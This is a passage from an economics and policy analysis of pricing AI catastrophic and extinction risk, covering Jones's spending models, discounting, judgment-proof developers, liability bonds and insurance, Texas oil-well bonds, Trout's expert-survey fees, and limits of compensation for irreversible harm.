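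Regulators who set separate charges for AI-made pandemics, attacks on power grids and loss of control could therefore end up with a total that society would never agree to pay. Extinction can happen only once, so preventing extinction by AI is less valuable if there is a serious chance that something else will kill everyone soon. In Martin and Pindyck's example, by contrast, the other danger makes prevention more valuable. Jones notes that his model could include such competing risks by discounting the future more heavily.

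### Jones on growth and existential risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built two kinds of model that weigh AI's danger against money. One, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for much faster growth, such as 10 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, Jones finds that people would accept a risk of about one in three.

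With risk aversion of 2 or more, the acceptable risk drops to about 2 percent or less, because utility then has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth adds little to the life of someone who is already comfortable. If AI also halved mortality, the acceptable risk would rise to about 25 percent. People would be trading one risk of death for another, and extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption.

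These results assume that people must choose between taking the gamble and giving up the growth. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a large risk. To justify a one-in-three gamble, a developer would therefore have to assume logarithmic utility and also show that waiting was impossible.

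### Jones on how much to spend

The 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of GDP to spend each year on reducing the risk. At the best level of spending, the share s satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more. The value of life, $10 million, is about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

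In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it rises. The baseline is a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one input.

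| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the danger arrives | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's general conclusion that the US should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

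Jones supports the large numbers with a comparison to COVID-19. The US gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. This shows that people will accept large costs to avoid deaths, though Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

The model's weakest input is its assumption about how much spending reduces risk. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, a fifth or almost none, and moderate changes in this assumption can reduce the optimal spending to zero. The model supports the claim that present spending is too low more convincingly than it supports a choice between 5 and 15 percent.

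The best level of spending in the model also differs from the expected cost of the risk. With everything else at the baseline, the best spending would be zero if the extinction risk were 0.1 percent. It would also be zero at one in a million, even though that risk has an expected cost of $82 billion. This is because the model's general safety program costs too much for what it achieves against such a small risk. A developer might still remove a one-in-a-million risk for $10 million by delaying a release, and a charge of $82 billion would give it ample reason to do so.

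### Future generations and discounting

These figures count only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones cautiously adds one future generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice as much because it is counted from birth. This triples the value at stake and raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Spending rises more slowly than the value at stake because each additional dollar is harder to give up and removes less risk.

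Longtermist philosophers would count far more people. Jones cites Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who emphasize that the existence of potentially trillions of future people depends on present decisions. At $10 million each, a trillion future lives would be worth $10,000 quadrillion, more than 100 times the value of everyone now alive. A one-in-a-million risk of losing them would then have an expected cost of $10 trillion.

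The answer depends heavily on whether later lives count for less. Economists usually discount future money at a rate that Weitzman writes as

r = ρ + ηg − ½η²s²

Here ρ measures impatience, g is economic growth and s is the uncertainty about growth. According to Nordhaus, the *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, argues for a ρ close to zero because today's emissions have long-lasting effects. Jones discounts at about 1 percent a year. Weitzman thinks the dispute over ρ matters less than the uncertainty about growth, since an unknown s can outweigh any reasonable choice of ρ.

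Future lives shouldn't necessarily be discounted as fast as future money. The Department of Transportation raises its VSL as incomes grow, and the same adjustment over centuries would cancel some or all of the growth term. The net rate could then be close to ρ. Suppose 130 million people are born every year forever, and each life is worth $10 million at birth before discounting. Adding their discounted value to the $82 quadrillion for people now alive gives the following totals.

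| Net yearly discount on future lives | Present and future lives together | Expected cost of a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives not counted | $82 quadrillion | $82 billion |
| 5% | $108 quadrillion | $108 billion |
| 1% | $212 quadrillion | $212 billion |
| 0.1% | $1,400 quadrillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

At 5 percent, future generations add less than a third to the total. At 0.1 percent, they make up nearly all of it.

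Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, offer a practical way around the disagreement. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist case, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which needs no special concern for the far future, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This is a good reason to base a charge on present lives. A company could also reasonably object if its bill rose more than tenfold because a regulator had changed its view of people who might be born in 500 years.

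### The view that no exchange rate is defensible

Others reject putting a price on extinction at all. A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that Jones leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. A broader objection is that the VSL is based on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, or accept as pay for bearing them. Nobody has asked humanity whether it accepts the risk of extinction, and no payment could reach the victims afterwards. On this view, a regulator should cap the probability of extinction or forbid the activity instead of setting a price.

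The usual reply is that a government's spending decisions imply a price for survival even if it refuses to name one. If it declines to spend $10 trillion on stopping a one-in-a-billion asteroid, it has implicitly put a limit on the value of survival. That is true, but tolerating a natural risk because prevention is too expensive differs from letting a company create a new risk for profit. The objection is therefore strong against treating $82 billion as the price of a licence to endanger everyone, but much weaker against using that figure to decide which precautions are worth their cost, since any regulator with a limited budget has to make that comparison somehow.

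### The quantity a bond could use

A bond can't use the total harm, because nobody could post it. It could use the expected cost of the additional risk that a developer creates:

charge = added probability of catastrophe × value of the harm

For example, a developer might promise to keep a dangerous model off the internet. If breaking that promise would add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected harm is $82 billion, and a regulator could base the size of the bond on that figure. The breach can be proved while there are still courts and people to pay. The table shows how the charge changes with the probability and with the value placed on the harm.

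| Added probability | $8.2 quadrillion (VSL scaled to world incomes) | $82 quadrillion ($10 million a life) | $10,000 quadrillion (a trillion future people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $8.2 million | $82 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in a million | $8.2 billion | $82 billion | $10 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $820 billion | $8.2 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $82 trillion | $820 trillion | $100,000 trillion |

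The amounts range from less than the price of a large housing development to many times the wealth of the world. A regulator could narrow the range by fixing the value of the harm in advance, for instance by multiplying the official value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of people now alive, and would then have to defend only the probability. But even with the value fixed at $82 quadrillion, the charge is $82 million if a breach adds a one-in-a-billion risk and $82 billion if it adds a one-in-a-million risk, and no existing test of an AI model can distinguish between those two risks.

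## Deterring an actor whose stake is smaller than the harm

A stake far smaller than $82 billion may be enough to deter a developer from releasing a dangerous model that it promised to keep off the internet. Suppose the release would earn the developer $50 million, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. The deterrence rule divides the gain by the chance of forfeiture, so a stake above $100 million would make the release unprofitable on average, however much harm it might do to other people.

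A small stake is enough to deter an actor only if the actor's gain is small. Trout describes the leading AI developers as competing in an existential race for market share. If a release that kept a company in that race were worth $20 billion, the stake would have to be $40 billion.

Carelessness is harder to deter. A developer that skips a safeguard is certain to save its cost, usually causes no disaster, and only slightly raises its chance of losing its stake.

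### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers, 1983) analysed how this weakens the incentive to take care when the parties are indifferent to risk and can't buy insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) extended the analysis to parties who dislike risk and can insure against it.

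A later paper, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, has the simplest version of the model. An owner spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of a harm h. If the owner has assets of y, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the assets and the harm. Society would want the owner to minimise x + p(x) × h. When y is less than h, extra care saves the owner less than it saves society, so the owner takes too little. Care decreases as assets decrease, and if assets are low enough, the owner takes no care at all.

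The owner may also take up an activity it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million.

In this model, y is everything the owner could lose, whether or not it is posted as collateral. If a court could already take all of a developer's $20 billion of assets, setting aside $1 billion of them as collateral adds nothing to the penalty. Collateral increases the penalty when the developer could otherwise put its assets out of reach, for example by pledging them to lenders who get paid before victims do.

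### How large a stake buys a $5 million safeguard

Suppose an AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion harm, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The safeguard meets this test because the reduction in expected harm is ten times its cost.

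For an owner with $100 million at stake, the safeguard reduces expected loss by only 0.5 percent of that, or $0.5 million, so the owner won't spend $5 million on it. The stake must reach $1 billion before the safeguard pays for itself.

The deterrence rule gives the same result if we treat the $5 million saved as the gain from a breach and 0.5 percent as the chance of forfeiture. That chance is so low because the owner is punished only if the missing safeguard leads to a disaster.

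Now suppose the owner can buy several safeguards at $5 million each, and each one halves the remaining chance of harm. The table shows how many the owner would buy, assuming it buys a safeguard even if it would only break even.

| Stake | Safeguards bought | Chance of the $10 billion harm | Safeguards plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | 1% | $100 million |
| $1 billion | 1 | 0.5% | $55 million |
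| $2 billion | 2 | 0.25% | $35 million |
| $4 billion | 3 | 0.125% | $27.5 million |
| $8 billion | 4 | 0.0625% | $26.3 million |

An owner with the full $10 billion at stake would also stop at four safeguards, because a fifth would prevent only $3.1 million of expected harm. A $2 billion stake, equal to a fifth of the harm, achieves 88 percent of the saving that an $8 billion stake does.

These thresholds assume that the owner knows the true risk. Trout expects overconfidence to be common among AI developers because the industry is young and many of its companies are venture-backed startups. An owner who believed the risk was a tenth of its true size would need $10 billion at stake before buying even the first safeguard.

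### Punishing the missing safeguard

A regulator can reduce the required stake by requiring the safeguard and inspecting for it. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding that it is missing, and the owner then forfeits its stake, a stake of $10 million is enough to make the $5 million safeguard worth buying. That is a hundredth of the stake needed when only a disaster triggers forfeiture.

This works for equipment and tests that an inspector can check, but less well for attention and judgment. Shavell's example is a nuclear company whose insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators. Similarly, a developer could install a required monitoring system but assign too few people to read its alerts.

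Courts can also consider, after an accident, whether the owner had taken proper care. Under a negligence rule, an owner that had done so owes nothing. If the safeguard counts as proper care, buying it removes the owner's entire 1 percent chance of losing the stake. Under strict liability, the safeguard removes only half of that chance, because the owner must pay for an accident even if it was careful. A stake of $500 million is therefore enough to make the safeguard worth buying under negligence, compared with $1 billion under strict liability.

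However, the court has to know what proper care was, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the developer's systems. Victims of a careful developer also receive nothing. And because careful developers don't pay for the harm that remains, they have less reason to ask whether they should run the model at all.

### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

A law could require owners to have a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance. Judgment-proof owners often won't buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 paper, a person with $30,000 considers insuring against a $100,000 liability. Seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the person could never be made to pay.

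In the 2005 paper, Shavell finds that the choice between an asset requirement and an insurance requirement depends largely on whether insurers can observe care. He proves that when they can, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. Suppose a developer must insure against the whole $10 billion harm and pays a premium equal to the expected loss. If the insurer can verify the $5 million safeguard, the premium is $50 million with it and $100 million without it. The $50 million saving gives the developer a good reason to buy the safeguard, even if it has few assets of its own.

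If the insurer can't observe the safeguard, the premium is the same with or without it. The insurer pays for the disaster, so the developer has no financial reason to spend the $5 million. The law would then make the developer less careful than it would have been uninsured, with its own assets at risk.

Partial insurance can also reduce care, because the premium uses up assets that the owner would otherwise stand to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs 2.49 and reduces the chance of a harm of 100 from 15 to 10 percent. Someone with assets of 50 takes the precaution, because it saves them 2.5 on average. If a law requires that person to buy enough insurance to bring assets plus cover to about 87, the premium leaves them only about 46 to lose. The precaution then saves them about 2.3 on average, which is less than it costs, so they stop taking it.

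A minimum asset requirement avoids this problem, but it can exclude businesses that ought to operate. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in the worst case but only $100,000 on average. A $2 million requirement would exclude an owner who could pay the $100,000 and would have run the plant fairly carefully.

Shavell concludes that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm. Owners whose assets are just below the harm already have nearly the right incentives, so letting them operate adds almost no recklessness, and some of them run worthwhile businesses.

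The case for leniency is weaker for AI developers. Shavell notes that companies that can borrow against future profits can pay premiums that would shut out a poor individual, so requiring them to insure fully is desirable if insurers can observe how much care they take. But nobody sells $10 billion of AI cover, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could observe care well enough.

### Evidence from Texas oil and gas wells

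Oil and gas producers are supposed to plug a well when they finish with it, but some go bankrupt instead and leave an "orphan" well, which can leak into groundwater. In June 2001, Texas passed a law that required every producer to post security against this. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses that law to measure what happens when judgment-proof companies have to post security.

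Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that two-fifths of these companies had revenue of about $86,000 a year or less. Boomhower estimates the damage from one orphan well at about $119,900, so a single orphan well could cause damage greater than such a company's annual revenue.

Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator, the Railroad Commission, had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that had posted security with that of producers that hadn't yet, in the same month. For other outcomes, he compared results before and after the law, using Louisiana as a check.

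| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in the year the rule took effect | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease among departing producers | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts per drilling rig | Down 51% to 69% |

The effects fell mainly on small companies, as the judgment-proof model predicts. Among the smallest fifth of producers, the share leaving the industry rose from 16.5 percent in 2001 to 28.3 percent in 2002. Among the largest fifth, it stayed at about 7 percent. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

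The evidence on departures and output is strong, because small producers' output showed no comparable fall around licence renewals in the three years before or after the change, and departures didn't jump in Louisiana. The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker, because Boomhower dates those changes from June 2001, nine months before anyone had to comply. Producers may have improved early to qualify for cheaper bonds, but something else could have changed in the same period. The 51 percent figure for blowouts comes from the comparison with Louisiana, while the higher figures use Texas data alone.

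Departing producers left about 16 orphan wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. At $119,900 per well, the reduction is worth nearly $19 million a year. Most of that value depends on assumptions about how often orphan wells contaminate groundwater and how much households would pay to prevent the contamination.

### Why small bonds worked

The bonds changed behaviour even though they covered only a small part of the damage. Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that they paid for one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015. *Managing Environmental Liability* compares bonds with states' spending on orphan wells and finds that the bonds fall short of the average plugging cost in 11 of 13 states. By the deterrence rule, a producer should walk away if forfeiting its bond costs less than plugging its wells.

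One explanation is that the bond also screens producers. In Texas they can post a surety bond, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or cash, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *P-5 Financial Assurance Instructions*. Surety bond premiums depend on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many of the worst producers left the industry, so part of the improvement came from their departure rather than from better practices among those that stayed.

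Plugging a well can also cost the state much more than it would have cost the producer. Boomhower quotes the Railroad Commission's warning that junk left in a well can increase the expected cost tenfold. A bond that covers a small share of the state's cost may therefore be close to what the producer would save by abandoning the well.

But deterrence of this kind leaves most of the cleanup unfunded. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up wells in 15 states at $151.3 billion if the government has to do it. High Country News reports that the money set aside in those states would cover less than 2 percent of that.

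Small producers object that larger bonds could make the problem worse. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) describes a federal rule that would raise the bond for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000. One operator said that tying up cash would leave less for plugging wells. The concern is reasonable for cash deposits, but producers in Texas left fewer orphan wells after the bond requirement there took effect.

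The Texas result supports bonds for the many small companies that deploy AI agents, where a surety can look at past incidents and refuse the worst applicants. It is less relevant to the leading developers. The largest oil producers hardly reacted to the rule, probably because they already had enough to lose from ordinary accidents. A leading developer may likewise already have enough to lose from a $1 billion harm, and a bond of ordinary size would do little to change how it handles the risk of a $1 trillion one.

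### Punitive damages after smaller incidents

No developer could post $1 trillion, so some proposals would make developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston Law Center proposes doing this through the courts. In Trout's summary, a developer that caused a smaller harm would pay punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation if that harm was correlated with an uninsurable risk.

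Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 10 percent chance of a smaller incident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller incidents, a court would add

(1/10,000 × $1 trillion) / 0.1 = $1 billion

to the damages for each one. The developer then pays $100 million on average, and it needs $1 billion of assets instead of $1 trillion.

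This works only if smaller incidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a smaller incident were 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would be $100 billion per incident, and most developers would be judgment-proof again. Developers would pay nothing for the risk of a catastrophe that no smaller incident preceded.

Trout raises four objections:

- The use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, and might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution.
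- Courts might struggle to find harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks.
- Their estimates would be improvised and would vary widely from case to case.
- The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety.

The third objection is serious because the charge is proportional to the estimated chance of catastrophe. In the example, a jury that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would add $10 billion, while one that put it at 1 in 100,000 would add $100 million.

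The numbers also support the last objection. A developer could halve its smaller incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. If the figures above were annual, its expected punitive damages would fall by $50 million a year, unless courts noticed that each remaining incident now indicated twice as much danger. The developer would also have a $1 billion incentive to conceal an incident. However, a court that examines a real failure may learn something about the system that no forecast contained.

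### Fees set by surveying experts

Trout proposes that developers pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. In return, the government would cover losses that private insurers won't. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. In a regular survey, developers and a larger number of independent experts would estimate how likely those disasters are.

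With a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. The developer pays it whether or not a disaster or smaller incident happens, so the fee works even if the developer could never pay for the disaster.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer. The method pays most for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30 percent of experts choose "1 in 10,000" when the group expected only 15 percent, that answer earns a bonus. Respondents do best by being honest if they have no other reason to lie and expect enough of the others to be honest.

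Developers have another reason to lie, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests either making the rewards for honest answers much larger or ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Under the second remedy, developers could still agree to lower everyone's estimates, though each could gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. But fines for collusion wouldn't stop a developer from exaggerating its competitors' risks on its own.

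Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if it works, it rewards honesty rather than accuracy. Experts could all sincerely believe the same wrong number, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to check it against. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, rewording the question doubled the median estimate of existential risk, and a similar rewording could double the fee.

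To encourage precautions, the fee must also depend on them. Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used in training. A fee based only on computing power would reward smaller training runs but not safer ones, much as the old government fee for nuclear plants could influence only reactor size. The survey could avoid this by asking about particular safeguards, but each additional question would require experts to judge a probability they can't observe.

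The money would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to those with many contributors. Under the standard formula for this kind of matching, five developers that each gave $1 million would attract another $20 million, while one that gave $5 million alone would attract nothing. The matching could help competitors fund research that benefits all of them, but it gives them a reason to trade contributions or pretend to be several contributors.

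The fee involves less litigation than punitive damages and, unlike them, doesn't depend on warning incidents. It is the better design for a sudden catastrophe if the estimates respond to what developers actually do.

### A model bill without a stake

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make leading developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill counts any of the following as catastrophic, in one event or over 12 months:

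- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- at least $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

It would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations that are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. Deployers would be exempt, and any contract making them cover a developer's liability would be void. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions.

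The institute argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This is plausible for smaller harms. A developer with $20 billion of assets could pay for a $1 billion harm in full, so it would have the right incentive to prevent one. If the harm were $1 trillion, the developer could lose at most $20 billion, or 2 percent of the harm.

The summary lists no duty to hold assets, buy insurance or post a bond. But the bill makes every leading developer in a model's chain of development liable for the whole harm, so when one developer builds on another's model, both companies' assets could be available to pay for it. Because of its $1 billion threshold, the bill adds no liability for most of the smaller incidents that Weil would use to charge developers early.

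### When the catastrophe also destroys the penalty

A stake deters an owner only if losing it would leave the owner worse off. A catastrophe could kill the owner, leave no court to order the forfeiture, or make money worthless. In any of these cases, forfeiture would add nothing to the owner's losses.

Suppose courts would survive only one in ten of the disasters that the $5 million safeguard prevents. The owner would then be a tenth as likely to forfeit the stake, so the stake must rise from $1 billion to $10 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself. The stake must be $1 trillion if courts would survive only one in 1,000, and no stake is large enough if they would survive none.

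Passing the risk to a government doesn't solve this. As Trout points out, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so the prospect of paying afterwards gives them no financial reason to prevent one.

The owner would still want to stay alive, but this protects other people only slightly. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1-in-10,000 chance of human extinction is an expected loss of about $1,000 for the owner and about $8.2 trillion for everyone alive. An owner who cares about other people will be more careful, but that extra care doesn't come from the stake.

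A stake can even lead an owner to guard against the wrong danger. Suppose an owner with $1 billion at stake can afford only one of two $5 million safeguards. One removes a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident, and the other removes a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. The first saves the owner $10 million in expected forfeiture and the second saves it nothing, so an owner that considered only its collateral would leave the risk of extinction in place.

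## Irreversible harm and the limits of compensation

A stake that fails to prevent a harm can still pay for it, but only if three conditions hold. Someone with a right to the money must be alive to claim it, courts and banks must still work so that the claimant can win a judgment and collect, and money must be able to replace what the claimant lost. A wrong purchase by an AI agent meets all three conditions, so a $50 refund can settle it.

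### Which harms money can repair

| Condition | Leak of customer records | Disaster that kills a million people | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can claim | Yes | Relatives and survivors, but not the dead | No |
| Courts and banks still work | Yes | Probably, though perhaps not in the worst-hit places | No |
| Money replaces the loss | Partly | Lost income and medical bills, but not the lives | No |

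After a data leak, a bank can refund fraudulent charges and issue a new card for a few dollars, but nobody can make a leaked medical history private again. A payment to the patient substitutes for the lost privacy, and it is still worth making because the patient is better off with the money than without it.

If a disaster killed a million people, none of the collateral could be paid to the dead, who lost the most. Money also buys only what the survivors can still produce. If the disaster halved a country's output and other countries couldn't make up the difference, paying out the collateral would move goods from some survivors to others without replacing the lost output.

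Extinction meets none of the conditions, so people could be compensated only in advance. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 to each person, and a developer could in principle pay everyone alive $10 before taking that risk, for a total of $82 billion. This would be a fee and not collateral, because the developer would lose the money whether or not anything went wrong. Anyone who refused the $10 would still bear the same risk as those who took it.

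### Nagaraj and Lee on capital

Banks use capital to absorb losses from bad loans, and collateral for AI agents is based on much the same idea. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the idea doesn't carry over to agents, because capital works only when losses can be measured in a common unit, absorbed additively and reversed, and the harm from agents meets none of these conditions.

A bank's capital and its loan losses are both measured in dollars, but one session with a faulty agent could lose money, expose customer records and break a regulation. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible rate for converting these harms into one another. Yet courts and regulators regularly set such rates, including the value of a statistical life, and people can use a rate to size a stake even if they dispute it.

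Capital is additive because a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. Nagaraj and Lee would have deployers hold "containment" instead, meaning controls such as human review, the ability to reverse an action, and limits on what the agent can reach. These controls can't substitute for one another, and each extra unit does less than the one before. In a simulation of a customer-service agent, the first units of review lowered the 99 percent VaR by about $4,056 each and the last by about $589. These differences explain why controls don't behave like capital, but they don't show that money is useless for the part of the harm that has a price.

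Their point about reversibility is much harder to answer. A bank can make up for a loss with later income, but nobody can recall a stolen dataset once others have copied it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only substitute for a buffer against such harm is to make the harmful action impossible, for example by never giving the agent the permission it would need.

### A limit that only prevention can meet

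They turn this conclusion into a theorem. Suppose a deployer must keep the expected shortfall (ES) of financial harm per session below some limit. It can use review, reversal and prevention. Without prevention, however much it spends on the other two,

ES ≥ θ × min(1, p/(1 − τ))

Here θ is the smallest size of an irreversible loss, τ is the confidence level, and p is the chance of such a loss in one session under the worst attack considered. If the right-hand side exceeds the limit, the deployer cannot comply without prevention.

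In their illustrative example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59 percent and τ is 99 percent. The right-hand side is then about $29,700, nearly 12 times the $2,500 limit. The simulated ES is even higher, about $148,000, because most irreversible losses are larger than the minimum. The cheapest design that met all the limits made 99 percent of the irreversible actions impossible.

The proof is short because it assumes that spending on review and reversal has no effect on irreversible losses. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If review stops an irreversible action with probability q, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q. The simulated ES from irreversible losses falls by the same proportion, because these losses occur in fewer than 1 percent of sessions.

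| Chance that review stops the action | Lower bound on ES | Simulated ES from irreversible losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $29,700 | $148,000 |
| 50% | $14,900 | $74,000 |
| 90% | $3,000 | $14,800 |
| 99% | $300 | $1,500 |

Review that worked more than about 98.3 percent of the time could therefore meet the $2,500 limit without any prevention. The theorem applies to systems where nobody can intervene between the agent's decision and its effect, and a deployer would have to show whether its own system is one of them.

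Another simulation in the same work drops the assumption and lets reviewers block 90 percent of the harmful actions they examine. Reviewers can't examine every action when many alarms arrive together, and about 660 irreversible losses per million sessions still occur. A deployer with a million sessions a year would probably find that unacceptable. The practical case for prevention therefore still holds, but it now depends on how good the reviewers are.

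Another difficulty with the example is that money can repair the harm, even though the action is irreversible. The action is an outgoing payment, typically of about $80,000, that nobody can recall. If a client lost $80,000 this way, the same amount from the deployer's stake would fully compensate them, but the theorem doesn't account for money paid to victims. Its conclusion applies much better to an agent that publishes instructions for making a pathogen, where no payment undoes the publication or the deaths.

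The theorem also concerns buffers held against harm and leaves out the owner's incentives. A deployer may still remove a dangerous permission to avoid losing a stake, even if that stake couldn't repair the damage.

### Environmental assurance bonds

Environmental economists faced a similar problem with new chemicals and industrial processes. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, observed that when other people will bear the harm, companies have little reason to look for "Thalidomide-type" results, named after the sedative that caused birth defects.

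Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a bond to change this:

1. The company pays directly for any damage already known.
2. It also posts a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. The money goes into an escrow account that earns interest.
3. The company gets the bond back, with part of the interest, only if it proves that the suspected damage has not happened or will not happen.
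4. If the damage does happen, the bond pays for repairs and compensates the victims.

Requiring a company to post a bond equal to the worst-case damage moves the burden of proof from the public to the company, and it makes research profitable. Suppose the worst case is $1 billion, the company could earn 10 percent on its money elsewhere, and the escrow account pays 4 percent. The bond then costs the company $60 million a year. If the company could prove half of that damage impossible with a $20 million study, and the regulator then released half of the bond, the company would save $30 million a year.

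The proposal is stricter than Shavell's minimum asset requirement, which is always lower than the harm. It also requires an estimate of the largest possible damage, which for human extinction would be the $82 quadrillion that nobody could post. A regulator who applied the rule literally would in effect be banning the technology, and might as well ban it explicitly. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, accepts that an activity without precedents gives no basis for a probability distribution, so the only evidence about its effects comes from research done before anyone introduces it. For AI, much of that evidence would come from the developer, which has a financial interest in recovering its bond.

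The refund condition is also hard to meet. A developer can show that its model has passed every test so far, but that doesn't prove the model will never help someone build a weapon. The developer never recovers the bond if the regulator insists on proof, but a regulator that accepts weak evidence may refund the bond before the harm appears.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on labour economics research into bonds that workers post against shirking to identify further problems with environmental bonds. It focuses on moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions, each of which has a counterpart in AI.

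- Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the bond as well as whoever posts it. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse honest workers, and a client who receives a deployer's stake has a similar reason to invent a breach.
- A liquidity constraint means that a careful party may simply not have the cash. A startup with $2 million can't post $10 million, however safe its agent is.
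- Legal restrictions can limit what an employer or a regulator may demand, or how much it may keep after a small breach.

The main example is pollution that runs off many farms into the same river. Nobody can easily tell which farmer should lose their bond, and the same problem would arise if harm came from hundreds of agents reacting to one another.

Shogren and colleagues also consider alternatives from the labour market, such as paying workers more than they could get elsewhere or raising their pay over time. In both cases the worker has something to lose without putting up any cash. A regulator could copy this by giving a new deployer a narrow licence and widening it after each year without a serious incident. The deployer would then have a growing stake in the form of future business it could lose. This wouldn't help with a catastrophe in the first year, and even a valuable licence can't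 be used to pay victims.

### The record of mine bonds

US regulators require financial assurance from mines, landfills, oil tankers and several other industries. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, reviewed how well these rules worked. The figures for hardrock mining (metals and similar minerals) were poor at that time:

- The federal Bureau of Land Management had identified 900 environmentally hazardous abandoned mines on its land.
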